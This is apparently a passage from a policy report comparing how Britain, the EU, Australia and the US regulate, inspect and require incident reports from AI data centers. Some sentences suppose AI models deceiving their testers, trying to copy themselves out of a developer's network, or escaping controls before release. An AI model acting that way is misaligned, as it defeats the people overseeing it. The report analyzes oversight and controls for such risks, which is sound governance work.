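If Congress did pass a law building on the label, the label would probably steer it toward security and resilience. The lead agency's staff would know about hackers, drones and power failures, and they would already have been discussing minimum security and resilience requirements with companies. A law about dangerous models would need a different test for who is covered, because it would have to reach developers that own no data center, and it would need officials with different skills.

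## What have Britain, the European Union and Australia required of designated data centers?

In September 2024 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, declared data centers critical national infrastructure, the British term for critical infrastructure, alongside energy, water and the emergency services. The government set up a team of officials to watch for threats, and promised operators priority access to the security agencies and help in reaching the emergency services during an incident. The designation had no law behind it and gave operators no new duties. According to the UK government's factsheet *Data centres*, updated in March 2026, there were still "no minimum requirements for cyber security or operational resilience".

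The factsheet's main example of the danger is a heatwave in July 2022, when two data centers serving a National Health Service trust failed and three hospitals lost most of their clinical computer systems. The trust spent £1.4 million on technology it had not planned to buy. British ministers concluded that operators needed binding duties, which the European Union and Australia had already imposed.

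### Britain's bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centers under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which already set security duties for services such as energy, drinking water and health care. The bill entered the House of Commons in November 2025 and passed to the House of Lords in June 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on November 24, and Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the Lords would take the bill up again on December 7. The bill cannot become law until both houses agree on one text.

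Operators would not have to comply immediately. The law firm Gowling WLG explains in *Regulating data centres* that ministers must first make further regulations and write codes of practice, which gives companies time to prepare.

The bill covers operators of data centers that can supply at least 1 megawatt to their computing equipment, or at least 10 megawatts if the owner uses the site only for its own computing. These thresholds are low for AI, since Colossus 2 has more than 1,200 times the capacity of the lower one. The British government can therefore cover both AI and ordinary data centers without having to distinguish them, and it can adjust the thresholds later. The duties don't apply to services that the intelligence agencies run or that handle secret government data, so Ofcom, the communications regulator, would have no role at a site running AI models on that data.

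Operators would have three months to register with Ofcom. They would have to manage risks to their systems, limit the effect of any incident and keep the service running. Ofcom could demand information, inspect sites and interview staff. If an operator failed to comply, Ofcom could order interim security measures and impose fines, including daily fines. The bill as introduced set the maximum fine for serious breaches at £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

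An operator would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a reportable incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. The National Cyber Security Centre, which helps British organizations defend their networks, would receive both. Operators would also have to tell affected customers, such as developers renting space.

The draft rules cover near misses as well as actual failures. They apply to incidents that threaten an operator's systems or the continuity of its service, and to "any other incidents" that have, or could have had, a significant impact in the United Kingdom. The last category might include harm done by a model, but ministers have not yet defined "significant", and the duty falls on the operator, who may not know what a tenant's model has done.

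### Orders from British ministers

The bill would also let the Secretary of State issue national security directions, according to *Meeting the cyber security challenge* by the law firm BCLP. In the original text, a minister could give one to a regulated company when a threat to its computer systems put national security at risk. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to £17 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. A minister could use a direction to make a data center operator take a step that Ofcom's ordinary rules did not require.

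In August 2026 the government proposed a second kind of direction, aimed at suppliers. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reported that a minister could order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a particular vendor, or to restrict, disable or remove its products. The idea came from the law Britain used to force the Chinese company Huawei's equipment out of its 5G networks.

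The supplier power is meant to counter spying and sabotage by hostile states, but it could also matter for AI. A minister who decided that a developer's model posed a national security risk might order a water company or hospital to stop using it. The order would go to the customer, and the developer could still sell the model to everyone outside the regime.

Much of this could be kept secret. Ministers would have to announce each direction and name the company that received it, but not the vendor. They could withhold details on national security or commercial grounds and forbid the company to discuss the direction. They could also skip the usual step of hearing from the company and the vendor first. Parliament would get an annual count of directions and the sectors affected.

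Members of Parliament had already argued about secrecy in February, when Ben Spencer, a Conservative technology spokesman, asked whether some part of Parliament could examine directions that the government had redacted. The minister said yes. Spencer returned to the question two weeks later on a point of order, after the committee had received a letter, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting)* (2026).

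### The European Union's two directives

The European Union has required more of data centers for longer, through NIS2, a directive it adopted in December 2022. Member states had until October 2024 to pass their own laws implementing the directive, but in May 2025 the European Commission was still pressing 19 of the 27 to finish.

NIS2 places data center service providers and cloud providers in its digital infrastructure sector. It covers medium-sized and larger companies and has no megawatt threshold. The largest companies count as "essential entities", which face the closest supervision. Company size is a poor guide to a site's importance, though most companies that can afford a 100-megawatt data center will be large.

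A bigger difference from Britain is that the preamble to NIS2 excludes data centers that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. A site like Meta's Prometheus, where one company owns the building and trains its own models, could therefore fall outside the European data center rules. In Britain, it would be covered once it reached 10 megawatts. Meta would still have duties in the European Union because it owns social networks.

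The company registers with the authorities of the EU country where it has its main establishment, usually the one where it makes its cybersecurity decisions. Irish officials might therefore supervise a site in Spain if its operator manages European security from Dublin. The Irish authority can ask its Spanish counterpart for help, but Spanish officials do not automatically have charge of the site.

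Covered companies must manage risks to their computer systems and the physical environment around them, plan for crises, and check the security of their suppliers. After a significant incident, they must send an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. The Commission defined significant incidents for data centers in a 2024 regulation. They include a complete outage, limited availability for more than an hour, and a breach of physical access to the site.

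Supervisors can make random checks on essential entities, inspect their sites, order security audits, scan their networks for weaknesses and demand documents and data. They can also issue binding instructions to prevent or repair an incident. National laws must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For medium-sized companies in the sector, officials generally step in only after signs that a company has broken the rules, and the maximum fine must be at least €7 million or 1.4 percent of turnover, whichever is higher.

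If a company keeps ignoring instructions, the authorities can have its certification or authorization temporarily suspended and can seek a temporary ban on its chief executive holding a management role. These penalties are for poor security, so an official could not impose them just because a well-secured data center housed a dangerous model.

The second European law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, deals with physical threats such as sabotage, terrorism and natural disasters. It required governments to identify their critical companies by July 2026, and these can include data center companies. But the directive exempts digital infrastructure from most of its duties, including those on risk assessments, background checks and incident reports, because NIS2 already covers that sector. The main effect of listing a data center company is to make it an essential entity under NIS2,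 whatever its size. Unlike in the United States, listing automatically brings a company under close supervision.

Britain chose a lighter version of the same approach. Its 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines match the European ones, but ministers would settle much of the detail later. Many of the substantive reforms need secondary legislation, according to the law firm Travers Smith in *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

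### Australia's Act and its step-in power

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 originally covered electricity, gas, water and ports. In 2021, Parliament extended it to 11 sectors, including data storage or processing. The main duties apply only to certain assets in that sector.

Australia treats a data center as a critical asset mostly because of who its customers are, regardless of the site's size. A site qualifies if its operator uses it wholly or primarily to serve Australian governments, or to store or process important data for companies that run other critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. The operator must also know that it is serving such customers.

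This test fits the official purpose well, because a modest data center holding hospital records can matter more than a huge one used for experiments. But it is a poor fit for frontier compute, because a site that trains models for one private developer may have no government or critical infrastructure customers and could escape the main duties however large it grew. The minister for home affairs can close some of this gap by privately declaring a particular asset critical, but only if publicizing its importance would create a risk.

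Operators of critical data centers in Australia must supply ownership and operating details for a government register, which the public cannot see. They must also keep a program for managing risks from hackers, staff, suppliers and natural hazards. Since 2022 they have had to report cyber incidents to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. The deadline is 12 hours for an incident with a significant impact on essential services and 72 hours for one with a lesser but relevant impact.

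Australia stands out most for what its government may do when a company cannot cope with an attack. The home affairs minister can authorize three escalating measures:

- **Information.** Officials order a company to hand over information about the incident.
- **Action.** Officials order the company to do something, or to stop doing it.
- **Intervention.** The Signals Directorate takes action on the company's computers itself.

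The minister must find that the incident has harmed or threatens a critical asset, that there is a material risk of serious prejudice to the country's stability, defense or national security, and that no existing regulatory system offers a practical and effective response. Before ordering the company to act, the minister must also find that it is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps. Intervention also needs the agreement of the prime minister and the defense minister. If they agree, the Signals Directorate can access and change data, install software, disconnect computers from a network and remove machines from the premises.

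In 2024, Parliament widened the first two measures to cover hazards other than cyberattacks, such as floods. Intervention remains limited to cyber incidents. An authorization lasts at most 20 days, and refusing to obey an order to act is a crime that can carry a prison sentence.

The minister can use these powers to stop machines as well as restart them, so they aren't only for keeping services running. But they apply only when an incident threatens infrastructure. If a developer trained a model that could deceive its testers, and no computer had been broken into, the minister would have no cyber incident to respond to.

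Singapore has chosen licensing instead. A law passed in October 2026 will cover about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers and allow fines of up to 10 percent of local turnover (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*).

### One site, three regimes

Imagine a 100-megawatt data center in each place. The operator provides the building, power, cooling and guards. A single AI developer rents the whole site, installs its chips, trains a model there and later runs it for customers. Under the British bill and the laws in force elsewhere, the position would be roughly this:

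| | Britain, if the bill passes | European Union | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who registers? | The operator, with Ofcom | The operator, in the country of its main establishment | Probably nobody, unless the site mainly serves governments or critical infrastructure |
| Who reports an attack or outage? | The operator, within 24 hours | The operator, within 24 hours | The operator of a critical asset, within 12 or 72 hours if it is a cyber incident |
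| Who can receive an order? | The operator, from Ofcom or a minister | The operator, from national authorities | The operator, from the home affairs department, during a serious incident |
| Is the developer covered as a tenant? | No | No | No |

Across the bottom row, the developer has no duties merely because it rents the site. But a developer that rents out computing capacity over the internet might have duties as a cloud provider, and British regulators could designate a developer as a "critical supplier" if its failure would seriously disrupt an essential service. Either set of duties would mostly concern the security of what the developer supplied.

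In Britain and the European Union, a data center operator would have to report a cooling failure that shut the site down for three hours. If a thief broke into the building and copied a model's weights, the operator would probably have to report the break-in. But if the theft happened entirely through the developer's own software, the operator might be unable to detect it, and the only company that knew, the developer, might have no duty to report it under these rules.

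If a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network while the data center hosting the model runs normally, the data center's operator has had no incident. The hospital may have to report the attack to its own regulator, so officials could learn of the harm from the victim without learning much about the model.

Australia's step-in power can apply to other assets in the listed sectors when an attack threatens a critical one. If the attack on the hospital were serious enough and still under way, the minister could perhaps authorize an order to the operator of the data center it came from. The order would have to concern that attack, and could not require the developer to show that the model was safe to release again.

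### Do the laws mention the models?

NIS2 mentions artificial intelligence mainly as a tool that could help companies detect attacks. It does not require anyone to test a model or to report what a model does when it works as intended, and the EU regulates models separately in its AI Act. The Australian duties also address threats to infrastructure, and neither law was written to address dangers from a data center's own workload.

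The original British bill had the same gap, and members of Parliament noticed it early. In February 2026, Spencer proposed that officials judging whether an incident was reportable should consider whether it involved a new kind of failure in a machine learning system, including failures caught in time (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). In March, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, answered a similar question by pointing to the bill's wider reporting rules for a "harmful cyber incident" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Those rules would cover an AI failure that was also a cyber incident, but would less easily cover a model giving a customer dangerous advice.

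An amendment from Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, would have gone much further by letting ministers take "last-resort powers" to shut down data centers, or the AI systems in them, in an AI security or operational emergency. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, backed the idea. Computer Weekly reported that 11 members supported it and that the government had not endorsed it. Unlike the Australian power, Sobel's would have explicitly covered AI emergencies. Shutting down a data center would not stop a model, however, if the developer had copies running elsewhere.

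The government then moved some way toward its critics. In September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. On October 12, Narayan, by then minister for AI, told Parliament that the government was considering how the bill could deal with "AI cyber and loss of control risks". Loss of control means an AI system acting beyond its instructions in ways people can't readily stop. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) gave the reporting of near misses as an example of how the bill could deal with these risks.

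Within about a week the government had proposed a new clause on AI. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require developers to test their models, with penalties for refusing. On Smith's reading, the law could cover a developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data center used its model.

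If the clause survives in the final Act and Smith has read it correctly, Britain's regime will be the first of these to provide for inspecting the model itself. That would be safety oversight in the full sense, achieved through a critical infrastructure law. But Smith's article is a polemic against the clause, and the government may use such powers less aggressively than an opponent fears. Smith also objects on practical grounds that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the United Kingdom compared with the United States. Heavier rules might raise that figure.

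The route through suppliers depends on an essential service using the model, so a developer might face no inspection while it trained a new system or used one only inside the company. Some dangers arise at that stage, when an untested model may escape its controls or help build its successor.

Britain still relies on cooperation for those models. Its AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical specialists, tests some of the most advanced systems before release, and Narayan told Parliament that ministers had been working with developers and the American government to keep that access. A power to require testing would let the institute insist if a developer refused, provided that the law covered the model before anyone depended on it.

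## Who could inspect a designated AI data center, and what would they see?

If Britain's bill passes, Ofcom will have the right to inspect data centers there. In the United States, designating AI data centers as a critical infrastructure sector would not give anyone the right to enter one. That right requires a statute. Congress has passed several such statutes for other industries, and they differ widely in what inspectors should look for. The most relevant to AI data centers is the law on the electric grid, which will soon apply to them without any designation.

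### Grid audits

After a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada in August 2003, Congress made reliability standards for the grid compulsory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, drafts the standards and enforces them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them and can also enforce them itself. As FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) explains, the commission can order NERC to produce a standard on a particular problem by a set date, but it can't write the standard itself.

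Federal regulations require NERC to stay independent of the companies it oversees while giving them fair representation. Power companies help draft NERC's standards and vote on them, so people who understand the equipment have a say in the wording, but companies that will have to pay for a rule can also argue for a weaker one before FERC sees it.

One family of standards, Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP), covers the security of the grid's control systems, including who can log in to a control room's computers and who can enter the room. Regional bodies working for NERC carry out most of the audits, and FERC runs some of its own. According to *FERC's 2025 Lessons Learned*, by Industrial Defender, a company that sells security products to utilities, FERC's staff request data, visit in person or remotely, interview employees at several levels, read documents and watch the computer systems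 operate.

FERC publishes general lessons from its audits without naming the companies, most recently in *2025 Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025). According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025), most of the audited companies' security procedures met the standards, though auditors found some possible violations. Under the 2005 law that made the standards compulsory, FERC can fine a company up to $1 million per day for each violation. The fine must be proportionate to the violation and take into account the company's efforts to fix it promptly.

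### Data centers enter the grid rules

In July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to file standards by the end of the year for "computational loads," which roughly means electricity demand from servers and related equipment. NERC had recorded several disturbances that these loads had caused or contributed to. Data centers protect their machines by switching to backup power when the grid's voltage dips. In July 2024, after a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia, about 60 data centers switched over almost at once. Demand fell by about 1,500 megawatts, leaving grid operators with more power than they needed.

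The U.S. Code (2014) already requires all users, owners and operators of the bulk power system to comply with reliability standards. But NERC had no registration category for data centers, so it proposed two (NERC, 2026), one for the company that owns a site and one for the company that operates it. OpenAI would not have to register merely because its models run at the Abilene site.

The proposal would cover sites with a load of at least 50 megawatts that connect to the grid at 100 kilovolts or more. The definition of a site names AI training and deployment alongside cryptocurrency mining and ordinary software, according to *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026), a presentation for the Texas utility CenterPoint Energy. NERC suggested 20 megawatts in April and raised the figure after receiving comments. The higher threshold would still capture 86 percent of the load that NERC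 expects data centers to have by the end of 2027. All five sites in Epoch AI's ranking have loads more than twelve times the threshold. However, a site that made all its own electricity and had no grid connection would not be covered.

NERC drafted three new standards that would require owners and operators to supply data for engineers' models of the grid, share operating data with grid operators, coordinate their protective equipment with the grid's, and record what happens during disturbances. Brinckman lists the existing standards whose language the drafters borrowed, and none is a Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) security standard.

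The drafts passed their final industry ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements as Large-Load Transfers Raise Stability*). In August, Brinckman expected approval in the first quarter of 2027.

Grid auditors may therefore become the first federal inspectors with compulsory standards written specifically for American data centers. They would learn how much power a site uses and how it behaves when the voltage drops. They would have no reason to ask what the computers were doing unless it affected power demand. Security standards could come later, since the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards rest on the same statute, but they would aim to stop hackers from using a data center to disturb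 the grid.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at American nuclear power plants, usually at least two at each. The practice began in the late 1970s, and the commission extended it to every plant after the accident at Three Mile Island. These resident inspectors visit the control room, follow maintenance work and read the plant's records of faults. Specialists join them to inspect areas such as radiation protection and security.

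Federal rules limit the plant owner's control over the inspectors. The owner must give them office space and let them move around as freely as regular employees. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived or is on the way, unless the inspector asks them to. The commission traditionally moves inspectors to another plant after about seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they oversee. A 2005 law requires the commission to test each plant's guards with mock attacks at least every three years.

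The main advantage of a resident inspector over an occasional audit is seeing how a site normally runs, since a site has time to prepare for a week-long visit. In a data center, a resident might notice guards propping open a door or technicians throwing away failed disks without wiping them.

Staffing would be manageable because there are few big AI sites. Two inspectors for each of the 99 sites Epoch AI was tracking would come to about 200 people, roughly twice the number of chemical security inspectors CISA had when their program ended. The total would be lower if the program left out sites abroad.

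### Chemical plants, until 2023

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) began in 2007 and were meant to stop terrorists from attacking chemical sites or stealing materials to make weapons. According to HSToday, a company had to report to the government if it held any of more than 300 listed chemicals above set amounts. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* calls this report the "top-screen". Officials used it to decide which sites were high-risk and sorted those into four tiers.

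The quantity and concentration of the chemicals mattered most, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office. About 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities, or 7 percent, counted as high-risk in 2023, so inspectors could focus on the places where an attack would do the most damage. One gap was that the program exempted public water systems, even though many store chlorine.

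Each high-risk site had to write a security plan that met 18 performance standards, including ones on its perimeter, access control, cybersecurity and staff vetting. The standards set the result and left the method to the company, so a remote warehouse and a city plant could protect themselves differently as long as CISA approved their plans. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years to check whether the company was following its plan, and CISA could order corrections.

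CISA officials told the GAO that inspectors had found some sites with incomplete or unmonitored intrusion alarms, and others with incomplete controls over mislabeled hazardous chemicals or unfinished background checks. These findings are good evidence for inspection because a company could have all of these problems even if its written plan looked fine.

CISA also checked workers' names against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies can't see. It was continuously vetting about 500,000 people when the program ended, and had found 13 who were on the list. The vetting cost about $500,000 a year for about eight years, or around $300,000 per match. Whether that was good value depends partly on how many people the check deterred from applying, which nobody can count.

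Congress had given the program an expiry date, and its authority lapsed on July 28, 2023. CISA's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* told companies that the agency could no longer make them report their chemicals, accept inspections or follow their security plans. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported that about 100 inspectors had moved to a voluntary program. Four months after the lapse, CISA estimated that at least 200 new facilities had acquired dangerous chemicals. The program had been checking 9,000 names a month, so about 36,000 checks had not happened.

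Congress has not restored the program. HSToday described a Senate bill that would have extended it to October 2028 and a House version that would have extended it to July 2025, but neither became law. CISA's voluntary replacement has shrunk. The GAO found that active staff supporting the chemical sector fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, and CISA has dropped most of its on-site assessments. The GAO recommended that CISA find options for voluntary vetting, but the Department of Homeland Security disagreed, citing the legal and practical difficulties of doing so without a regulatory framework.

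The GAO also asked for the old inspection data, which officials had used to spot trends across the industry, and found that CISA no longer keeps them in a form auditors can readily review. If Congress let an AI inspection program lapse, the program could lose its records in the same way, along with the staff who knew how to interpret them.

Sites would be easier to find under a chemical-style program for AI than they were for CFATS inspectors, because chlorine tanks can sit unnoticed in an ordinary warehouse but a huge data center can't. However, the two-year CFATS inspection cycle would be too slow for AI. If the size of the largest data center kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about tenfold between inspections.

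### The EPA's rules on chemical accidents

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also regulates many of the same plants under a separate program for accidents, the Risk Management Program. It covers roughly 12,000 sites that hold more than a threshold amount of any of about 140 toxic or flammable substances (2,500 pounds for chlorine). Its core requirements date from 1996, though the Trump administration has been reconsidering some requirements that the EPA added in 2024.

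The owner must work out how a worst-case release would affect the neighbors. For a toxic gas, the rules assume that everything in the largest vessel escapes within ten minutes, in calm weather that lets the cloud linger. The owner calculates how far the gas could travel before it was too dilute to cause serious harm, then estimates how many people live within that distance. The owner must also report the site's accidents from the past five years, plan for emergencies and submit an updated plan at least every five years.

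Plants that use the more dangerous processes must also analyze how equipment could fail, maintain it, train its operators, and review the hazards before making a significant change. EPA inspectors can visit to check all of this, but they reach only a small share of sites each year.

This protects people from the facility, whereas CFATS aimed to stop terrorists. The two aims can conflict, because details that help neighbors prepare for a leak might also help an attacker choose a target.

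An AI rule patterned on the EPA's would make the developer describe the worst harm its model could plausibly cause and show what it had done to prevent it. The duty to review hazards before a change would carry over fairly easily, because developers keep updating their models. Requiring a history of past accidents would also be simple if officials could agree on what counts as an accident. The worst-case calculation would be much harder. Engineers know how chlorine spreads, but there is no accepted formula for how many people a model could help a criminal hurt. Officials would probably have to rely on tests of the model and expert judgment, which leave more room for argument than a calculated danger radius.

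### Telephone networks

Britain strengthened its rules for telephone and internet networks in the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021. Providers must identify and reduce the risks of a security compromise, and prepare for one. To check compliance, Ofcom can send an assessment notice requiring the provider to show documents, make staff available for interviews, admit an inspector to its premises and let the inspector watch the network being run.

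Ofcom can also order the company to test its own network or to let somebody else test it, and the company has to pay Ofcom's reasonable costs. A hired team that tries to break in can find out whether a password policy works, which an inspector can't learn by reading it. The maximum fine for failing in the security duties is 10 percent of turnover, or £100,000 a day if the failure continues.

American regulators have much less power over telephone companies' security. In January 2025, after Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several American networks, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an existing wiretapping law required carriers to secure their networks. It also proposed making them certify each year that they had a security plan. The commission withdrew the ruling in November 2025 and said it would rely on cooperation with the carriers. Telephone networks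 were part of a critical infrastructure sector throughout, but that label didn't give officials a power like Ofcom's to send in a test team.

Ofcom checks that outsiders can't tap or disable a telephone exchange, and it leaves what callers say to the police. Neither country's telecoms regulator inspects networks to find out what callers are planning. An inspector who took the same approach to a data center would check whether the developer's model was protected from theft and would leave its behavior for someone else to examine.

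### What an inspector could learn at Abilene

If Congress gave inspectors the right to enter Oracle's data center at Abilene, where OpenAI runs its models, they could answer some questions about the site much more easily than others.

| Question | Where the evidence is | Closest existing inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Do the fences, locks and alarms work? | At the site | American chemical security, before 2023 |
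| Has anyone vetted the people with access? | Company records and government watchlists | American chemical security, before 2023 |
| How many AI chips are there? | At the site and in purchase records | None, though grid rules would cover the power they use |
| Could someone steal the model's weights? | Partly at the site, partly in the developer's own systems | British telecoms testing |
| What can the model do? | Wherever someone can run it | None |
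| Did the developer test it properly? | The developer's records | None, though EPA inspectors read similar records at chemical plants |

Inspectors from the old chemical security program could probably have inspected perimeter security with little retraining. Vetting would need more than the terrorist watchlist, because a person stealing model weights for a foreign intelligence service would probably not be on it. The government would have to check for foreign ties and financial problems, as it does for security clearances, which is slower and more intrusive.

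An inspector could count the chips, though this would be tedious, and check the count against delivery records and the site's power use. The count would put a ceiling on how much computing the site could do. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second could do at most about 8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, and in practice they would do considerably less. If a law set special rules for training runs above a certain size, the ceiling would help officials tell whether a company could have carried one out at the site. It wouldn't prove that the company had done so, and a developer could spread a large run over several sites.

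Power use can also suggest whether a data center is training a model. When thousands of chips train one model, they tend to work and pause together, so their power demand rises and falls in step. Demand from customers using finished models is usually less regular. An engineer might recognize a training run from the meter but couldn't tell what the model was learning, and a company can obscure the pattern by using batteries to smooth its demand.

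Protecting the weights involves both companies. Oracle can show an inspector how data leaves the building, what happens to old disks and who enters the data halls. But OpenAI decides which of its employees and programs can read the weights, and a thief with an OpenAI engineer's login may not need to go near Abilene. A break-in test of the British kind would be the best way to find such weaknesses. It would have to cover OpenAI as well as Oracle, because otherwise the testers could try to get past only the defenses that Oracle controls.

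Apart from helping to prevent theft, an inspector at the site could also help with safety oversight by checking a developer's claims about how it uses the machines there. If a developer said it was testing a risky model on machines with no internet connection, the inspector could examine the network equipment to see whether that was true. If a company promised to stop a training run, the inspector could confirm that the machines had gone idle. These checks concern the building's equipment, so they suit people who know networks and power systems.

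Nobody can identify a model's dangerous abilities just by reading its weights. Specialist evaluators have to run the model and try to make it misbehave. They can do this from any office if the developer gives them access, so a right to enter the data center adds very little.

A visit to Abilene also wouldn't show whether OpenAI had tested a model before releasing it, because OpenAI keeps those records and Oracle may never see them. At Prometheus, an inspector could at least ask the right company, since Meta both owns the data center and develops the models. But if Congress had created the inspection power to protect the data center from attack, Meta could reply that its test results were irrelevant to the inspection.

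## What would have to be reported, and would an AI safety incident count?

Inspectors see a data center only when they visit, so officials rely on companies to report what goes wrong the rest of the year. The Congressional Research Service notes that such reporting has often depended on a company's willingness to disclose an attack that could damage its reputation or bring legal trouble.

Congress tried to change that with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). In a brief for Congress, Jaikaran (2024) describes the law as a change of policy, because critical infrastructure status had previously created no duties by itself.

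The reporting duty has not taken effect. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024, missed an October 2025 deadline for the final version, and sent that version to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. It was still there on November 10, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA. The law firm Wiley pointed out in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the final text isn't public, so nobody outside government knows how much CISA has changed. The 2024 proposal is the best available guide.

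### What the proposal would require

CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) would require a company to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of when it "reasonably believes" that one has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The company would then have to send updates whenever it learned something important, until it told CISA that the incident was over.

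The proposal defines a substantial cyber incident in two steps. There must first be a cyber incident, meaning an event that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority," an information system or the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information on it. The incident must then have at least one of four effects:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the company's systems
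- a serious impact on the safety and resiliency of its operations
- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver services
- unauthorized access to its systems or private information through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud provider

In CISA's examples, a ransomware attack that encrypts a core business system would probably count, and so would an employee secretly copying sensitive data to a flash drive. A public website going down for a few minutes probably would not, nor would malicious software that antivirus tools caught before it ran.

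The word "actually" excludes near misses. CISA acknowledged that some other reporting rules cover potential harm, with good reason, but it concluded that Congress had limited CIRCIA to harm that had already happened. If a model tried to copy itself out of a developer's network and a firewall stopped it, the developer would not have to report it. Britain's bill would also cover incidents that could have had a significant impact.

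The words "without lawful authority" exclude most accidents. A company that is unsure of the cause must report an incident if it reasonably believes that someone acted unlawfully, but not once it knows that nobody did. Amazon's October 2025 outage began with an internal fault, so Amazon would not have had to report it under CIRCIA.

A report would have to describe the affected systems, the weaknesses the attackers exploited, the company's defenses, and any malware or clues to the attackers' identity. The company would have to keep the evidence for at least two years. CISA would share what it learned with other agencies, although the Act limits how regulators may use it.

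If CISA heard about an incident that a company had not reported, CISA could ask the company for information and then issue a subpoena. If the company ignored the subpoena, CISA could refer the case to the Justice Department, and the company could also lose its federal contracts.

### Are AI companies covered already?

The proposed rule would cover companies that belong to one of the 16 sectors and are either too big to count as small businesses or meet a special criterion for their industry. CISA estimated that more than 300,000 organizations would qualify.

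The first test is easy to pass. CISA wrote that the overwhelming majority of organizations belong to at least one sector, and gave law firms, advertising agencies and think tanks as examples of those that generally don't. A company that sells software or rents out computers easily fits in the information technology sector.

The size limits vary by industry, from 100 to 1,500 employees or $2.5 million to $47 million in annual income, according to Jaikaran. OpenAI and Anthropic take in billions of dollars a year, and Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are far larger.

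Most of these companies would also qualify under the special criteria for information technology, which apply regardless of size. One criterion covers any company that knowingly supplies technology to the federal government. Another covers companies whose software has certain kinds of privileged access, including direct access to computing resources. An AI agent that runs commands on a customer's computer would probably meet that description.

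The reporting duty would cover incidents anywhere in the company. CISA rejected requests to limit reports to attacks on critical systems, so Meta would have to report a serious breach of its advertising business as well as one at Prometheus. The British bill instead ties an operator's duties to its data center service.

Designating AI data centers would therefore bring few new companies under the rule. The most likely additions would be small research labs with no product on sale. Such a lab might rent a great deal of computing power and still count as a small business, and it might not meet the technology criteria either. CISA could cover these labs without creating a new sector by adding a criterion for developers of advanced models.

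CIRCIA might not cover a new sector. The Act refers to the sectors "as defined in Presidential Policy Directive 21", the 2013 directive that NSM-22 replaced. Both documents list the same 16 sectors, so this makes no practical difference now. But if a president added a 17th, a company that belonged only to that sector could argue that Congress had never included the sector in the Act.

Designation could matter more if the final rule is much narrower. Some commenters asked CISA to cover only companies that own or operate critical infrastructure as the 2001 statute defines it. CISA refused in 2024, partly because it would receive too few reports to spot patterns. If it has since reversed that decision, OpenAI could argue that it only rents space in someone else's infrastructure. An official finding that AI models or data centers are critical would then help settle whether the rule covers OpenAI.

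The rule may end up somewhat narrower. Mascellino reports that many commenters wanted a smaller scope and less overlap with other federal rules. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule around existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Even if CISA dropped the size test, the special criteria would still cover companies that sell AI to the government.

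### What other industries report

Electricity, telephone and chemical companies already have to report certain events, usually much faster than CIRCIA would require.

| Industry | Example of an event that triggers a report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | An uncontrolled loss of at least 300 megawatts of customer demand for 15 minutes | 1 hour, to the Department of Energy |
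| Electricity | More than 50,000 customers without power for an hour | 6 hours, to the Department of Energy |
| Telephone networks | An outage of at least 30 minutes that could affect 900,000 user-minutes | Usually 2 hours, to the Federal Communications Commission |
| Chemicals | An accidental release that kills someone, puts someone in the hospital or does at least $1 million of damage | 8 hours, to the Chemical Safety Board |
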